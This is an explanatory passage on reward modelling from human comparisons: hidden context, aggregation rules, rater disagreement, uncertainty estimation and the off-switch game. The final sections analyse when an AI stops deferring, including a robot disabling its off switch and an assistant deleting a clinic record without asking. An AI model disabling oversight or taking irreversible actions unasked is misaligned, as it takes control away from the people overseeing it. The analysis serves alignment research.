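The rater in the CUDA example misjudged the AI because part of its work was hidden. Reward models usually lack information too, because developers pool answers from many people without recording who gave which. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the instructions they were following or the day of the week.

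Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grants less. This saves most users a little reading, but some of the others may never find out how they could afford college.

### How a reward model combines people's answers

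Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if every pair of responses is equally likely to come up, a reward model trained on unlimited data ranks responses by their Borda count. This is a well-known voting rule, which they define as

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ P(a preferred to b)

where n is the number of responses, the sum runs over every response b, and P is the share of all answers that favour a. The proof follows from how training works. The Bradley-Terry model fits best when each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins.

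With noiseless answers, a response's Borda count is also its average position in the raters' individual rankings. How strongly a rater prefers their favourite does not affect the count.

This can still produce the right order. Suppose each person's reward for a response is the population average plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every response, then under mild conditions the learned ranking matches the ranking by average reward. In the college example, the distribution differs between responses because a minority cares far more about the grants than anyone cares about the other content.

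A Borda count also depends on which other replies a reply is compared with. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of user. One type values replies X, Y and Z at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. Y has the highest average value, 5. Even with unlimited data, DPO ranks Y first if Z makes up 2% of the sampled replies, but ranks X first if Z makes up 4%. This happens because X beats Z more often than Y does, so a larger share of comparisons with Z helps X.

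To see how common the problem might be, Shirali and colleagues estimated the rewards of different political groups from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Varying how often each option was sampled could change the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top option for 136.

### Sixty per cent against forty

Suppose 60% of raters value reply A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. Everyone answers without noise. A second population is the same, except that the 40% value B at 1.

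| Population | Answers for A | Average value of A | Average value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal intensities | 60% | 0.6 | 4 |
| Equal intensities | 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 |

B is better on average in the first population and A in the second, but anonymous answers favour A by 60 to 40 in both. A million more answers would only make the 60% estimate more precise. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) treats the probability that people prefer one response to another as the basic object that comparison data encode. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such anonymous answers can always rank responses by average utility.

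Noise in people's choices helps somewhat. If people follow the Bradley-Terry formula, those who prefer A by 1 choose it 73% of the time, and those who prefer B by 10 almost never choose A. A then wins 44% of comparisons in the first population and 55% in the second, so the majority of comparisons now favours the better reply in each population.

But this depends on the numbers. If the 60% valued A at 3, A would win 57% of comparisons, even though its average value would be 1.8 and B's would be 4. A would also win 57% if everyone valued it about 0.29 more than B.

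How much average utility can this cost? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work this out for rewards between 0 and 1, multiplying reward differences by β in the Bradley-Terry formula. If each person answers one question and there are many options, then for any method there are populations where the best option is worth

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

times as much, on average, as what the method achieves. This is about 2.5 when β is 5, and it holds with unlimited data. In their construction, a small minority values one option at 1 and the rest at 0, while the majority very slightly prefers the rest. With the right group sizes, every comparison splits 50–50 and nothing in the answers marks out the better option. Standard RLHF has a worse guarantee, especially when the developer also limits the KL divergence from the starting model.

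### Several answers from each person

More answers from each person reveal more about intensity than the same number of answers from strangers. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, use a formula that shows why. If someone chooses A over B with probability p, the difference between their rewards (with β = 1) is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = Σ (pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ) / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

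Here pᵏ is the chance that the person chooses A k times in a row. A developer who gets k answers from each of many people can estimate the average of pᵏ. With one answer per person, the developer can estimate only the first term, however many people take part. Each further answer per person adds a term, and the remainder shrinks exponentially.

Aiyer and Shao show that ranking options whose average utilities differ by at least Δ takes on the order of log(1/Δ) answers per person and task, and that no method can succeed with fewer in the worst case. Real datasets may not reach even this modest number. The chatbot comparison site LM Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in its January 2024 data, an average of fewer than three per user, and the method needs repeated answers to the same question.

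In the two-group example, ten answers each would make a preference of 10 look like one of about 2.9. That is enough to put B ahead, but it still understates how much people want B. Someone with a preference of 10 would choose A only about once in 22,000 times, so measuring that preference accurately would take a huge number of repeats.

To compare people, the calculation also assumes that everyone's answers are equally noisy, so someone who answers carefully looks like someone who cares a lot. Repeating the question cannot distinguish the two. The developer could instead ask how long each person would wait for the reply they prefer, but would still have to assume that everyone dislikes waiting about equally.

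### Helpful and harmless labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a case where the hidden context was known. In some comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful and honest response. In the others, they chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both, and the combined training data did not include which instructions the raters had followed.

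They then used jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick an AI into giving harmful help. For each prompt, the reward models scored a safe response and a harmful one. The third column shows how often each model's scores matched raters' judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

| Labels | Reward model | Agrees with raters on helpfulness | Prefers harmful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | One score | 72.6% | 52.4% |
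| Harmlessness only | One score | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both | One score | 68.2% | 25.1% |
| Both | Distribution, average score | 66.2% | 32.1% |
| Both | Distribution, cautious score | 66.2% | 13.4% |

The bottom two rows show their alternative, distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of rewards for each response instead of a single number. The version in the table gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced rewards. Another version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and sets

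P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard bell curve. A harmful but useful response wins under one set of instructions and loses under the other, so the model learns a wide spread for it. The cautious score is the reward at the bottom 1% of the predicted distribution, which is low when the spread is wide. With the second version, the cautious score reduced the rate of preferring harmful responses from 30.5% to 20.3% and cost two points of accuracy.

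A developer can also use the spread to detect that something is missing from the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of the variation in rewards that the responses explained. For the version with a mean and standard deviation, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined.

A wide spread is a useful warning sign, but it does not identify the cause, because random answers can also produce one. The proof about average utility also still applies when we predict a distribution. The cautious score works well here partly because most of us agree that a response should lose if it does badly on harmlessness. If the two sets of labels came from two political parties, avoiding everything that either party disliked would be much more debatable.

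### How disagreement limits accuracy

A reward model that doesn't know who is answering can't predict everyone's choice correctly when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one response, the model can be right about at most 80% of them on that pair. Its maximum held-out accuracy is the average share of people in the majority across all pairs.

Raters often disagree in recent datasets. *TaP* (2025) reports that its human raters agreed nearly 80% of the time, above the 60% to 75% range it uses for comparison. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs.

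That paper treats its experts' 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of a model trained on their labels. Its own model reached 65.7%, and it attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs. I don't think that follows, because an agreement rate doesn't determine the ceiling, as with OpenAI's contractors. With 71.4% agreement, a perfect predictor of a single expert's answers could score anywhere from 71.4% to about 83%, depending on how the disagreements are spread over pairs, so the model could be anywhere from about 6 to 17 points below the ceiling. Having three experts label each pair doesn't narrow this range, because the rate at which three randomly chosen experts agree can be calculated from the rate at which two do.

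Larger panels give more information. *TASTE* (2026) had five raters judge each pair of AI-generated graphic designs. A randomly chosen rater agreed with the panel's majority 74.1% of the time. A model that got every clear pair right and guessed on the split ones would match the majority 76.7% of the time. *TASTE* treats any accuracy above 78% as a likely sign of a faulty test.

Developers can raise the ceiling on prediction accuracy by recording who gave each answer, since a model could then predict each person separately. They can also raise it by replacing people with AI raters. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. Using AI raters makes the labels easier to predict but doesn't resolve the disagreements among people.

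### Asking the same person twice

Raters may disagree because some were careless or because they want different things. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends treating inattention and unclear guidelines as noise to fix, and disagreement that comes from the question itself as information to keep. A developer can repeat questions to tell which is which.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, compare situations in which anonymous answers always split 50–50:

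| Situation | Two people disagree | One person's two answers differ | "No preference", if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always want A and half always want B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

They prove that anonymous forced choices determine only the overall share for each option. Repeated questions add a measure of lasting disagreement:

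disagreement between people − disagreement with oneself = τ/2

τ is the variance across people of each person's long-run average answer, where an answer for A counts as 1 and an answer for B counts as −1. It is 1 when half the people always want A and half always want B, and 0 in the other two situations. Letting people say they have no preference makes it possible to tell those two situations apart.

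Depending on the situation, a developer would want to average out the noise, personalise the AI, or ask further questions. In simulations where the anonymous answers were matched across situations, a rule that used only those answers picked the right response at a rate close to chance. Adding a few dozen repeats and a few dozen answers with a "no preference" option made the choice reliable.

People don't always agree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose between chatbot replies to questions they had previously asked, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons, with a rate of 74% where they had first called one reply much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but people agreed with themselves about as often as the experts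 on research reports agreed with one another. An agreement rate of around 70% between people is therefore weak evidence that they want different things.

In other tasks, each person is consistent but people still disagree with each other. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used a five-point scale to score how similar two responses were. When they saw a pair again with the order reversed, every new score was within one point of the old one. Agreement between raters ranged from 0.33 to 0.61, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They were judging similarity, but preferences could follow the same pattern.

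Reversing the order of the replies matters because someone who always picks the one on the left would otherwise look consistent. A long delay between repeats also helps, since people may remember their earlier answer. Repeating a comparison still does not distinguish a steady bias from a lasting preference, or show whether inconsistent answers come from carelessness or from having no settled preference.

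### Learning what groups want and deciding between them

Recording raters' identities is not enough if they are all choosing between similar responses. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Participants chose among responses to everyday prompts, including some responses the researchers had selected to express different values. For example, someone coping with a loss might want a reply that affirms their faith or one that offers secular comfort. Preferences varied widely within each country, but 21 language models mostly wrote secular responses that emphasised self-expression.

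When a model wrote four responses to a prompt in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Comparisons within the other sets can't show who would have preferred a traditional response. Asking a single model for four responses that represent diverse values raised the figure to 60%, and every training method the researchers tried then learned people's differing preferences better. Asking one model in this way worked better than sampling from all 21 models. The researchers used it to collect 233,319 comparisons, with at least ten raters for each of more than 2,500 sets of responses.

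More data of this kind can show what each group wants. It doesn't decide how much weight each group should get. Suppose the developer knows everything about the population with unequal intensities, including that 40% of people value B at 10. Reasonable rules still give different results:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Follow the majority | A |
| Maximise average value | B |
| Minimise the largest loss to anyone | B, which costs its opponents 1, while A costs its opponents 10 |
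| Follow one person chosen at random | A 60% of the time, B 40% |

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how developers who know individual preferences could train a model to follow rules like these. One option is to maximise a weighted total of people's welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. If the model instead follows a person chosen at random, nobody gains by misreporting what they want. People can gain by misreporting under the Borda count, and they have a reason to exaggerate if the rule is to maximise average value.

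The average is less neutral than it may seem, because it lets a few people with extreme preferences outvote everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous. Shirali and colleagues use the average in their own work but still call the choice of rule "inherently a social and policy question".

The rule also determines which data the developer needs. Anonymous answers are enough to follow the majority on A and B, or to follow a random person, because both rules depend only on the 60%. Maximising average value also requires knowing how strong people's preferences are. By the test from Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity about that strength is harmless under the first two rules but harmful under the third, so it makes sense to choose the rule before paying for more comparisons.

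Personalisation sometimes avoids the choice. The college chatbot could ask about family income and tell low-income students about Pell Grants. But this works only when a reply mainly affects the person who reads it. If someone asks for help with a cyberattack, giving them the reply they prefer ignores the people they plan to attack.

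## Testing whether more of the same data can help

A developer whose reward model has stopped improving can pay for more comparisons of the same kind or for something different. In the small examples so far, we could tell which was worth paying for because we knew what the developer was missing. Young gives a statistical test for developers who don't know, but it can return only one of the two possible answers, and it requires information about real raters that nobody has. Developers are left with rougher checks, some of which researchers have already run.

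### One bit that no amount of training data removes

Young's example from the first section has a hidden switch, J, that is equally likely to be on or off. All the training questions come from region 0, where the answers are coin tosses. But the developer wants to predict an answer in region 1, where the answer shows whether the switch is on.

The uncertainty about that answer starts at 1 bit. Any sequence of a million coin tosses is as likely with the switch on as with it off, so the uncertainty is still exactly 1 bit after a million training answers. One answer from region 1 reduces it to zero.

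Young generalises this by splitting uncertainty into parts. If T is the answer the developer wants to predict and D_n is a set of n training answers, then

H(T | D_n) = H(T | J, D_n) + I(J; T | D_n)

with each term averaged over the datasets that might arise. The first term on the right is noise, which would remain even if the developer knew J. The second is the amount that knowing J would remove, and we can call it U(n). Let U_same be the lowest level that unlimited data from the same source could bring U down to, and U_wider the lowest level within reach of a wider set of sources.

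| Kind of uncertainty | Amount | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The first term on the right | 0 bits |
| Sample-reducible | U(n) − U_same | 1 − 1 = 0 bits |
| Mechanism-reducible | U_same − U_wider | 1 − 0 = 1 bit |

The bottom row depends on what the developer can do. If nobody could ask a question in region 1, U_wider would also be 1 bit, and the mechanism-reducible part would be zero.

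Researchers often measure uncertainty about the model by the second term in the formula, but also define it as the part that more data removes. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition. In the example, the second term is 1 bit, but more data removes none of it. The bit can't be classified as noise instead, because the noise is also zero. Young argues that this conflict matters even if nobody means the definition literally and "more data" includes data from elsewhere, because engineers still build systems on the literal version. For example, some systems respond to high uncertainty by collecting more data from the usual source.

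Checking calibration would not expose the problem. A model is calibrated if, for example, its 70% predictions come true 70% of the time. Across many copies of the example, a model that always gives 50% in region 1 is perfectly calibrated, because the switch is on in half of them.

### When informative questions are rare

A real training set may contain a few informative questions. Suppose a share η (eta) of the questions are informative because they come from region 1. One answer to such a question removes the one bit of uncertainty, so the average number of bits left after n answers equals the chance that none of those questions has turned up, (1 − η)ⁿ. Reducing this average to 0.01 bits takes about 4.6/η answers, which is 4,600 if one question in 1,000 is informative and 4.6 million if one in a million is.

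All of this uncertainty is sample-reducible by Young's definition whenever η is above zero. But if only one answer in a million is informative, a developer who can collect 100,000 answers will still have about 0.9 bits of uncertainty on average, and might as well treat the source as useless.

Young proves that the amount of data needed also grows as 1/η when the answers in region 1 are noisy. If they are wrong a share ε of the time, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains until n reaches

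1 / (2η(1 − 2ε)²)

With 10% noise and one informative question in 1,000, this is about 780 answers. Ten answers taken from region 1 would leave less than 0.01 bits of uncertainty.

Knowing how many of the existing comparisons bear on a given question is therefore useful. If a developer reads 300 comparisons at random and none concerns deleting files, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the comparisons in the dataset do. That share is only a rough guide, because a reward model can apply what it learns about one subject to another, and the check works only for questions that somebody has thought of.

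### What a new answer is worth

Young's test relies on an exact formula for how much a new answer Z reduces U on average:

reduction = I(J; Z | D_n) − I(J; Z | T, D_n)

The first term is how much the answer reveals about J, and the second is how much it would reveal about J to someone who already knew T. Suppose J now stands for everything unknown in the clinic example, and T is whether the assistant should ask before deleting a record. A well-placed question about medical caution gives 1 bit of information about J. It would give the same bit to someone who already knew the rule for records, so its value for predicting that rule is 1 − 1 = 0. The formula from Houlsby and colleagues in the first section contains only the first term, so a developer who used it could keep choosing questions that are informative about J but don't help predict T.

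If a data source provides no information about J, the first term is zero and the reduction can't be positive, so more data from that source will either leave U unchanged or raise it.

Data can raise U. Suppose J and T are two separate coin tosses. Knowing J would not help predict T, so U is zero. If someone then reveals whether the two coins match, knowing J would reveal T, so U rises to 1 bit. The developer is no worse at predicting T than before, since there was 1 bit of uncertainty about it all along. That bit used to count as noise, but knowing J would now remove it.

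### A test that can only refute

If a source reveals nothing about J, U never falls as data from that source accumulate. A statistically significant fall therefore refutes the claim that the source cannot help. To run the test, we estimate U at a smaller and a larger sample size, averaging over m simulated datasets at each size. With M candidates for J and a tolerated false alarm rate of α, each estimate gets a margin of

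t = log M · √(log(2/α) / (2m))

and the test rejects the claim if U falls by more than the two margins combined.

Young tested this on random curves. The learner sees noisy points between −3 and 3 on a line and must predict the curve's height at 8. In one control, two families of curve behave identically between −3 and 3, but one swings more widely outside that range, so the learner can't tell which family the curve belongs to, however many points it sees inside the range. In the other control, one family varies more everywhere, so the points do help. Each run compared 2 points with 24, using 8,000 simulated datasets at each size and a false alarm rate of 5%. This gives a combined margin of 0.021 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

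| Control | Average change in U | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Points cannot help | 0.00000 nats | 0 of 10 |
| Points can help | −0.0359 nats | 10 of 10 |

When Young moved the target to 4, closer to the data, increasing the number of useless points from 2 to 32 raised U from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats. The theory had predicted this small rise.

A failure to reject doesn't prove that more of the same data can't help, since slow progress can look flat and U can even rise before it falls. For two families that differed in how quickly their curves wiggle, U rose until there were about 12 points and then declined, so comparing 2 points with 12 would have shown no fall. A rejection shows only that the source removes some of the uncertainty, and the rest could still be mechanism-reducible.

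The larger obstacle for developers is that the test needs a known prior. Young could calculate U exactly because the simulation specified both families and their probabilities. The simulation could also produce 16,000 fresh datasets for each run. A developer has one set of human answers and no list of every reward function people might have, so the test would need a trustworthy estimate of U from the trained models. Young leaves open whether even weaker evidence is possible without a known prior.

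### Why agreement between models is not knowledge

The usual substitute for U is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. Young tested this in the two-region example with 10% noise in region 1. Eight small neural networks learned to predict answers in region 1 across many copies of the problem, each with its own hidden switch. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats by the end, while the true value of U remained 0.368 nats throughout.

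All eight networks had learned the right prediction, which was 50% because the switch is on in half the copies and nothing in the input reveals its position. Measuring U correctly would have required half of them to predict 90% and the other half 10%. Training them well removed the differences between them that were supposed to represent the uncertainty.

Reward models are in a different position, because each learns from a single dataset that may leave many of its weights undetermined. Young studies this with linear models that have 60 weights and only 20 training examples. Training changes the weights only in directions that the examples constrain. In every other direction, each model keeps its random starting values, so the variance of their predictions for a new question x is

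α² · ‖P_N x‖²

where α is now the scale of the starting weights, and P_N x is the part of the question that the training examples don't touch. If the true weights come from a distribution with scale τ, the correct variance is τ²‖P_N x‖². Doubling α therefore quadruples the disagreement, though the data and the real uncertainty are the same as before. In experiments with 256 models, the formula had a median error of 1.9%, and disagreement matched the true value only when α happened to equal τ.

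This suggests a particular danger for reward models that share a base model. They start from nearly the same weights, so they may agree about untested questions only because training never made them differ.

Afrin and Shihab's formulas point the same way. For k reward models whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the expected disagreement is

σ²(1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k

provided that the models have no differing overall biases on a prompt. Adding this to the variance of the average model's error gives exactly σ². If the individual errors stay the same size, then, less disagreement means a worse average. With five models and independent errors, disagreement is 0.8σ² and the average's error variance is 0.2σ². With a correlation of 0.9, disagreement drops to 0.08σ² and the error variance rises to 0.92σ². In a small test with real reward models, a panel of four was worth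 only about 1.5 independent ones.

Disagreement does carry some information about error in familiar situations. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) tests this in models that predict how a physical scene will change. For predictions one step ahead, in situations like those in training, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the error. It ranked errors less well for predictions further ahead. When predictions at all distances were pooled, the number of steps ahead ranked the errors as well as disagreement did.

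High disagreement is also easier to interpret than low disagreement. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models built on the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model were trained on the same preference dataset, yet their scores for benchmark responses differed quite a bit, and by more than harmless constant offsets. Training evidently hadn't settled those scores, but the size of the disagreement doesn't show whether more data from the same source would.

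### Four uncertainty methods compared

Developers who want an uncertainty estimate for a reward model have several methods to choose from. *RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, compares four:

- 20 small networks on top of one fixed language model
- eight lightly modified copies of the whole model
- a single model with random parts switched off at each prediction
- a Bayesian calculation for the final layer alone

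Each gives a response a score and a range around that score. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges of the two responses don't overlap. The study's main measure rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalises confidence in wrong ones.

No method was best across all the datasets and model sizes, and the starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs than when it was a general-purpose model. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the study attributes to overconfidence. A number that depends this heavily on the developer's starting model is hard to regard as a measure of what the feedback leaves open.

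*RewardUQ* also wasn't designed to show whether more data would help. It checks predictions against benchmark labels and follows the common assumption that the Bradley-Terry formula accounts for all the noise, so it treats any uncertainty about the reward as a lack of knowledge. None of the four methods separates the uncertainty that more comparisons would remove from the uncertainty that needs a different source of information.

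### Checks for a real reward model

A developer can still gather evidence about particular causes. Researchers have tried some of the checks below on real reward models, while others are inferences from the theory.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it cannot show | Tried on real reward models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot gains against the logarithm of the data | Slow progress that looks like a halt | Why a flat curve is flat | Yes |
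| Repeat questions to the same people | Noise and unstable answers | Steady biases | On raters; using it to judge what more data would add is an inference |
| Train different base models on the same data | Scores that come from the base model | Errors the models share, or which model is right | Yes |
| Add a small batch of a different kind of feedback | Uncertainty that the usual comparisons cannot reduce | Anything that both kinds miss | With a large dataset; the small batch is an inference |
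| Change the situation | Rewards that differ only outside the usual setting | Differences that the new situations don't expose | No; this is an inference |

Since gains grow roughly with √log M in Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the plot should have a logarithmic scale. A developer could train on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the data, and see whether each doubling still improves accuracy. The test set has to be large enough to detect the improvement. At 70% accuracy, 1,000 test comparisons give a standard error of about 1.4 points, more than the 1.1 points each doubling added for Stiennon and colleagues. Scoring all the models on the same comparisons makes differences between them easier to detect, because they will get many of the same ones wrong.

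The choice of test can also affect when learning appears to stop. Wang and colleagues used their 72-billion-parameter reward model to pick the best of 256 responses. Results on the benchmark AlpacaEval were best after 600,000 training pairs, but results on Arena Hard kept improving until about 10 million. Arena Hard's AI judge is instructed to value concise answers, while AlpacaEval's is asked only to pick the best output and, without length control, tended to favor longer ones. A developer who used only AlpacaEval might have stopped after about 6% of the data that improved results on Arena Hard.

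Asking people the same question again helps show how much of the remaining error is noise. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people who had strongly preferred a reply chose it again 74% of the time. Slight preferences were less stable, so the researchers built their reward model from only the 291 strong ones, and it predicted 72.8% of choices correctly. As with OpenAI's contractors, the best possible score is uncertain. Here it lies between 74% and about 85%, even before accounting for the small repeat sample, so the reward model could have as little as 1 point or as much as 12 points left to gain. Asking each question four times would narrow that range.

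Repeating a question doesn't show whether raters understand "helpful" differently. To detect such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking several questions about the same concept and recording information about who answered.

Reward models based on Llama and Gemma favoured different words after training on the same comparisons, which exposed preferences inherited from their base models. Checking whether this gap shrinks with more data would not replace Young's test, because the eight networks in Young's experiment came to agree while the uncertainty stayed the same. The gap could also shrink because the models trained for longer. To check for this, researchers could train the models for equally long on a smaller dataset, so that only the amount of distinct data differs. If the gap shrinks just as much, longer training is probably the cause. Even if the new data closes the gap,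 the models may have learned the same rater bias.

The most direct way to look for mechanism-reducible uncertainty is to collect a different kind of feedback. Comparisons, for example, don't record how much each improvement matters. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error, worth 100, and another improves the style of two other replies, worth 0.2 each. Comparing the models prompt by prompt favours the second by two to one. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no method using only such comparisons can always select the best model, even when all the preferences belong to a single developer.

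For more than 25,000 pairs of responses, they therefore asked five people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. This took the raters roughly 6 to 10% longer than choosing alone. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained only on the choices. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, since only the first model had learned from the kind of answer used in the test. The result is still evidence that the choices left out something people could report, though nobody had to pay the amounts they gave.

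The theory suggests that a much smaller batch could detect such a gap. If two candidates disagree about a question and answers are 90% reliable, each answer multiplies the odds by 9, and three that agree multiply them by 729. A fair trial would train one copy of the reward model on the new data and a second copy on the same number of extra ordinary comparisons, then see which improved more on the question of interest. The new source also needs checking. When Afrin and Shihab used two learned judges as outside measures of quality, the judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

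Changing the situation can separate rewards that always agree in the usual one, such as the finish reward and the arrival reward in the example with two routes. Højmark and colleagues used a similar method on o3 by changing its beliefs about what the grader wanted, but they were testing a trained AI, not a reward model. To test a reward model, a developer could collect comparisons of unfinished tasks and set some aside for testing. If training on the others greatly improves the model's predictions on the test set, and training on the same number of ordinary comparisons does not, then ordinary comparisons are a poor source of information about how people judge unfinished tasks. For the clinic's assistant, the new situation would be a record that it is about to delete.

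## What an AI that defers out of uncertainty does when feedback stops informing it

An assistant that is about to delete a clinic's record has to decide whether to ask first and whether to accept the answer. One proposal for getting it to do both is to build AIs that try to give people what they want but start out unsure what that is. Such an AI has a reason to let people stop it, because they may know that its plan is bad. But this reason lasts only while people can still tell it something useful.

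### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the proposal as a simple game. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person, where U can be negative. It can act without asking, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot is designed to maximize value to the person, but only the person knows U.

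Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, the person allows the action only when it is good, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The advantage of deferring over the robot's best choice alone is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) = 6 − 2 = 4

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than acting. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either above or below zero, however confident it is. For example, if the robot is 99% confident that U is +10 and gives a 1% chance to -10, acting has an expected value of 9.8 and deferring 9.9. A robot that is certain of its goal has no such reason to defer. If it thinks the person might wrongly switch it off, it does better by disabling the switch.

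### Uncertainty without information

The result depends on a link between the person's choice and U. In the table, the robot's beliefs stay fixed and only the person's way of responding changes.

| How the person responds | Value of deferring | Advantage over acting |
|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | 6 | 4 |
| Correctly 90% of the time | 5 | 3 |
| Correctly 60% of the time | 2 | 0 |
| By tossing a coin | 1 | −1 |
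| By approving everything | 2 | 0 |

If the person responds correctly with probability q, deferring is worth 10q − 4. Deferring is then better than acting directly only if q is above 0.6, the probability that the robot would be right if it acted without asking. If the person's response doesn't depend on U and they approve with probability p, deferring is worth 2p, so it is never better than acting directly, which is worth 2.

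The robot is equally unsure about U in every row, so its uncertainty alone can't explain why it defers. The LessWrong forum post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* argues that people who expect uncertainty to make an AI cautious should think about expected information gain instead. An AI that expects to learn nothing more will act on the average of the utility functions it still considers possible, however many there are. The post adds that expected information gain tends to fall to zero fairly quickly.

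Some information also has no effect on the decision. If the person is right 55% of the time, a refusal lowers the chance that the action is good from 60% to about 55%, but acting still looks better to the robot than switching off. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that consulting a person has no decision value if no possible answer would change the best action.

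In one example, five radiologists and an image classifier judged chest X-rays for five conditions. The radiologists' readings improved the classifier's predictions on average. When correctly finding a condition and correctly ruling one out counted equally, all 25 combinations of radiologist and condition included cases where the reading would change the best decision. When correctly ruling one out counted five times as much, only seven combinations did. Changing the rewards made most of the radiologists' advice irrelevant to the decision, even though they knew as much as before.

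### Listening and obeying

Deferring to a person is a stronger commitment than hearing their opinion, because it means doing what they decide. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which a small chance of a misleading answer is enough to make deferring the worse choice. An assistant called Rob is considering an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and deferring to an Alice who always answers correctly is worth 40.5. If Rob thinks there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading, perhaps because he misheard or she is fooling herself, he does better by booking without asking. At 2%, he would book the hotel whatever she said, so hearing her answer would neither hurt nor help.

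An AI should sometimes ignore people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But Neth points out that ignoring a person is reasonable only if the AI's prior is reasonable. Making an AI defer out of uncertainty was attractive because developers would not have to specify people's values correctly in advance. If a small chance of error is enough to end deference, they have to get the prior right instead.

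Asking also takes people's time. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines how the off-switch result depends on feedback being free. Suppose that deleting a clinic's record without asking saves work worth 1, but does harm worth 100 if people object. The assistant's base model gives odds of 1,000 to 1 that they don't object, and comparisons between medical replies can't change those odds. Deleting without asking is worth about 0.9 on average, and asking first is worth about 1, before counting the interruption. If the interruption does harm worth more than about 0.1, the assistant will delete the record without asking, even though one answer would have removed this mechanism-reducible uncertainty.

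A developer could strengthen the AI's reason to wait by making it less sure of itself. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies produces less value, and that the loss grows more steeply when the AI has more actions to choose from.

### When the AI knows what the person knows

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the off-switch game to cases where the person and the AI have seen different things. It assumes that the person reasons perfectly and that both want the same outcome. The AI can then always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows.

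Between these extremes, an AI may act alone even though the person knows something useful. In one example, an AI has code for deleting files and knows whether the code is old or new, while only the user knows which version of the operating system is running. The payoffs for running the code are:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| System 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| System 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

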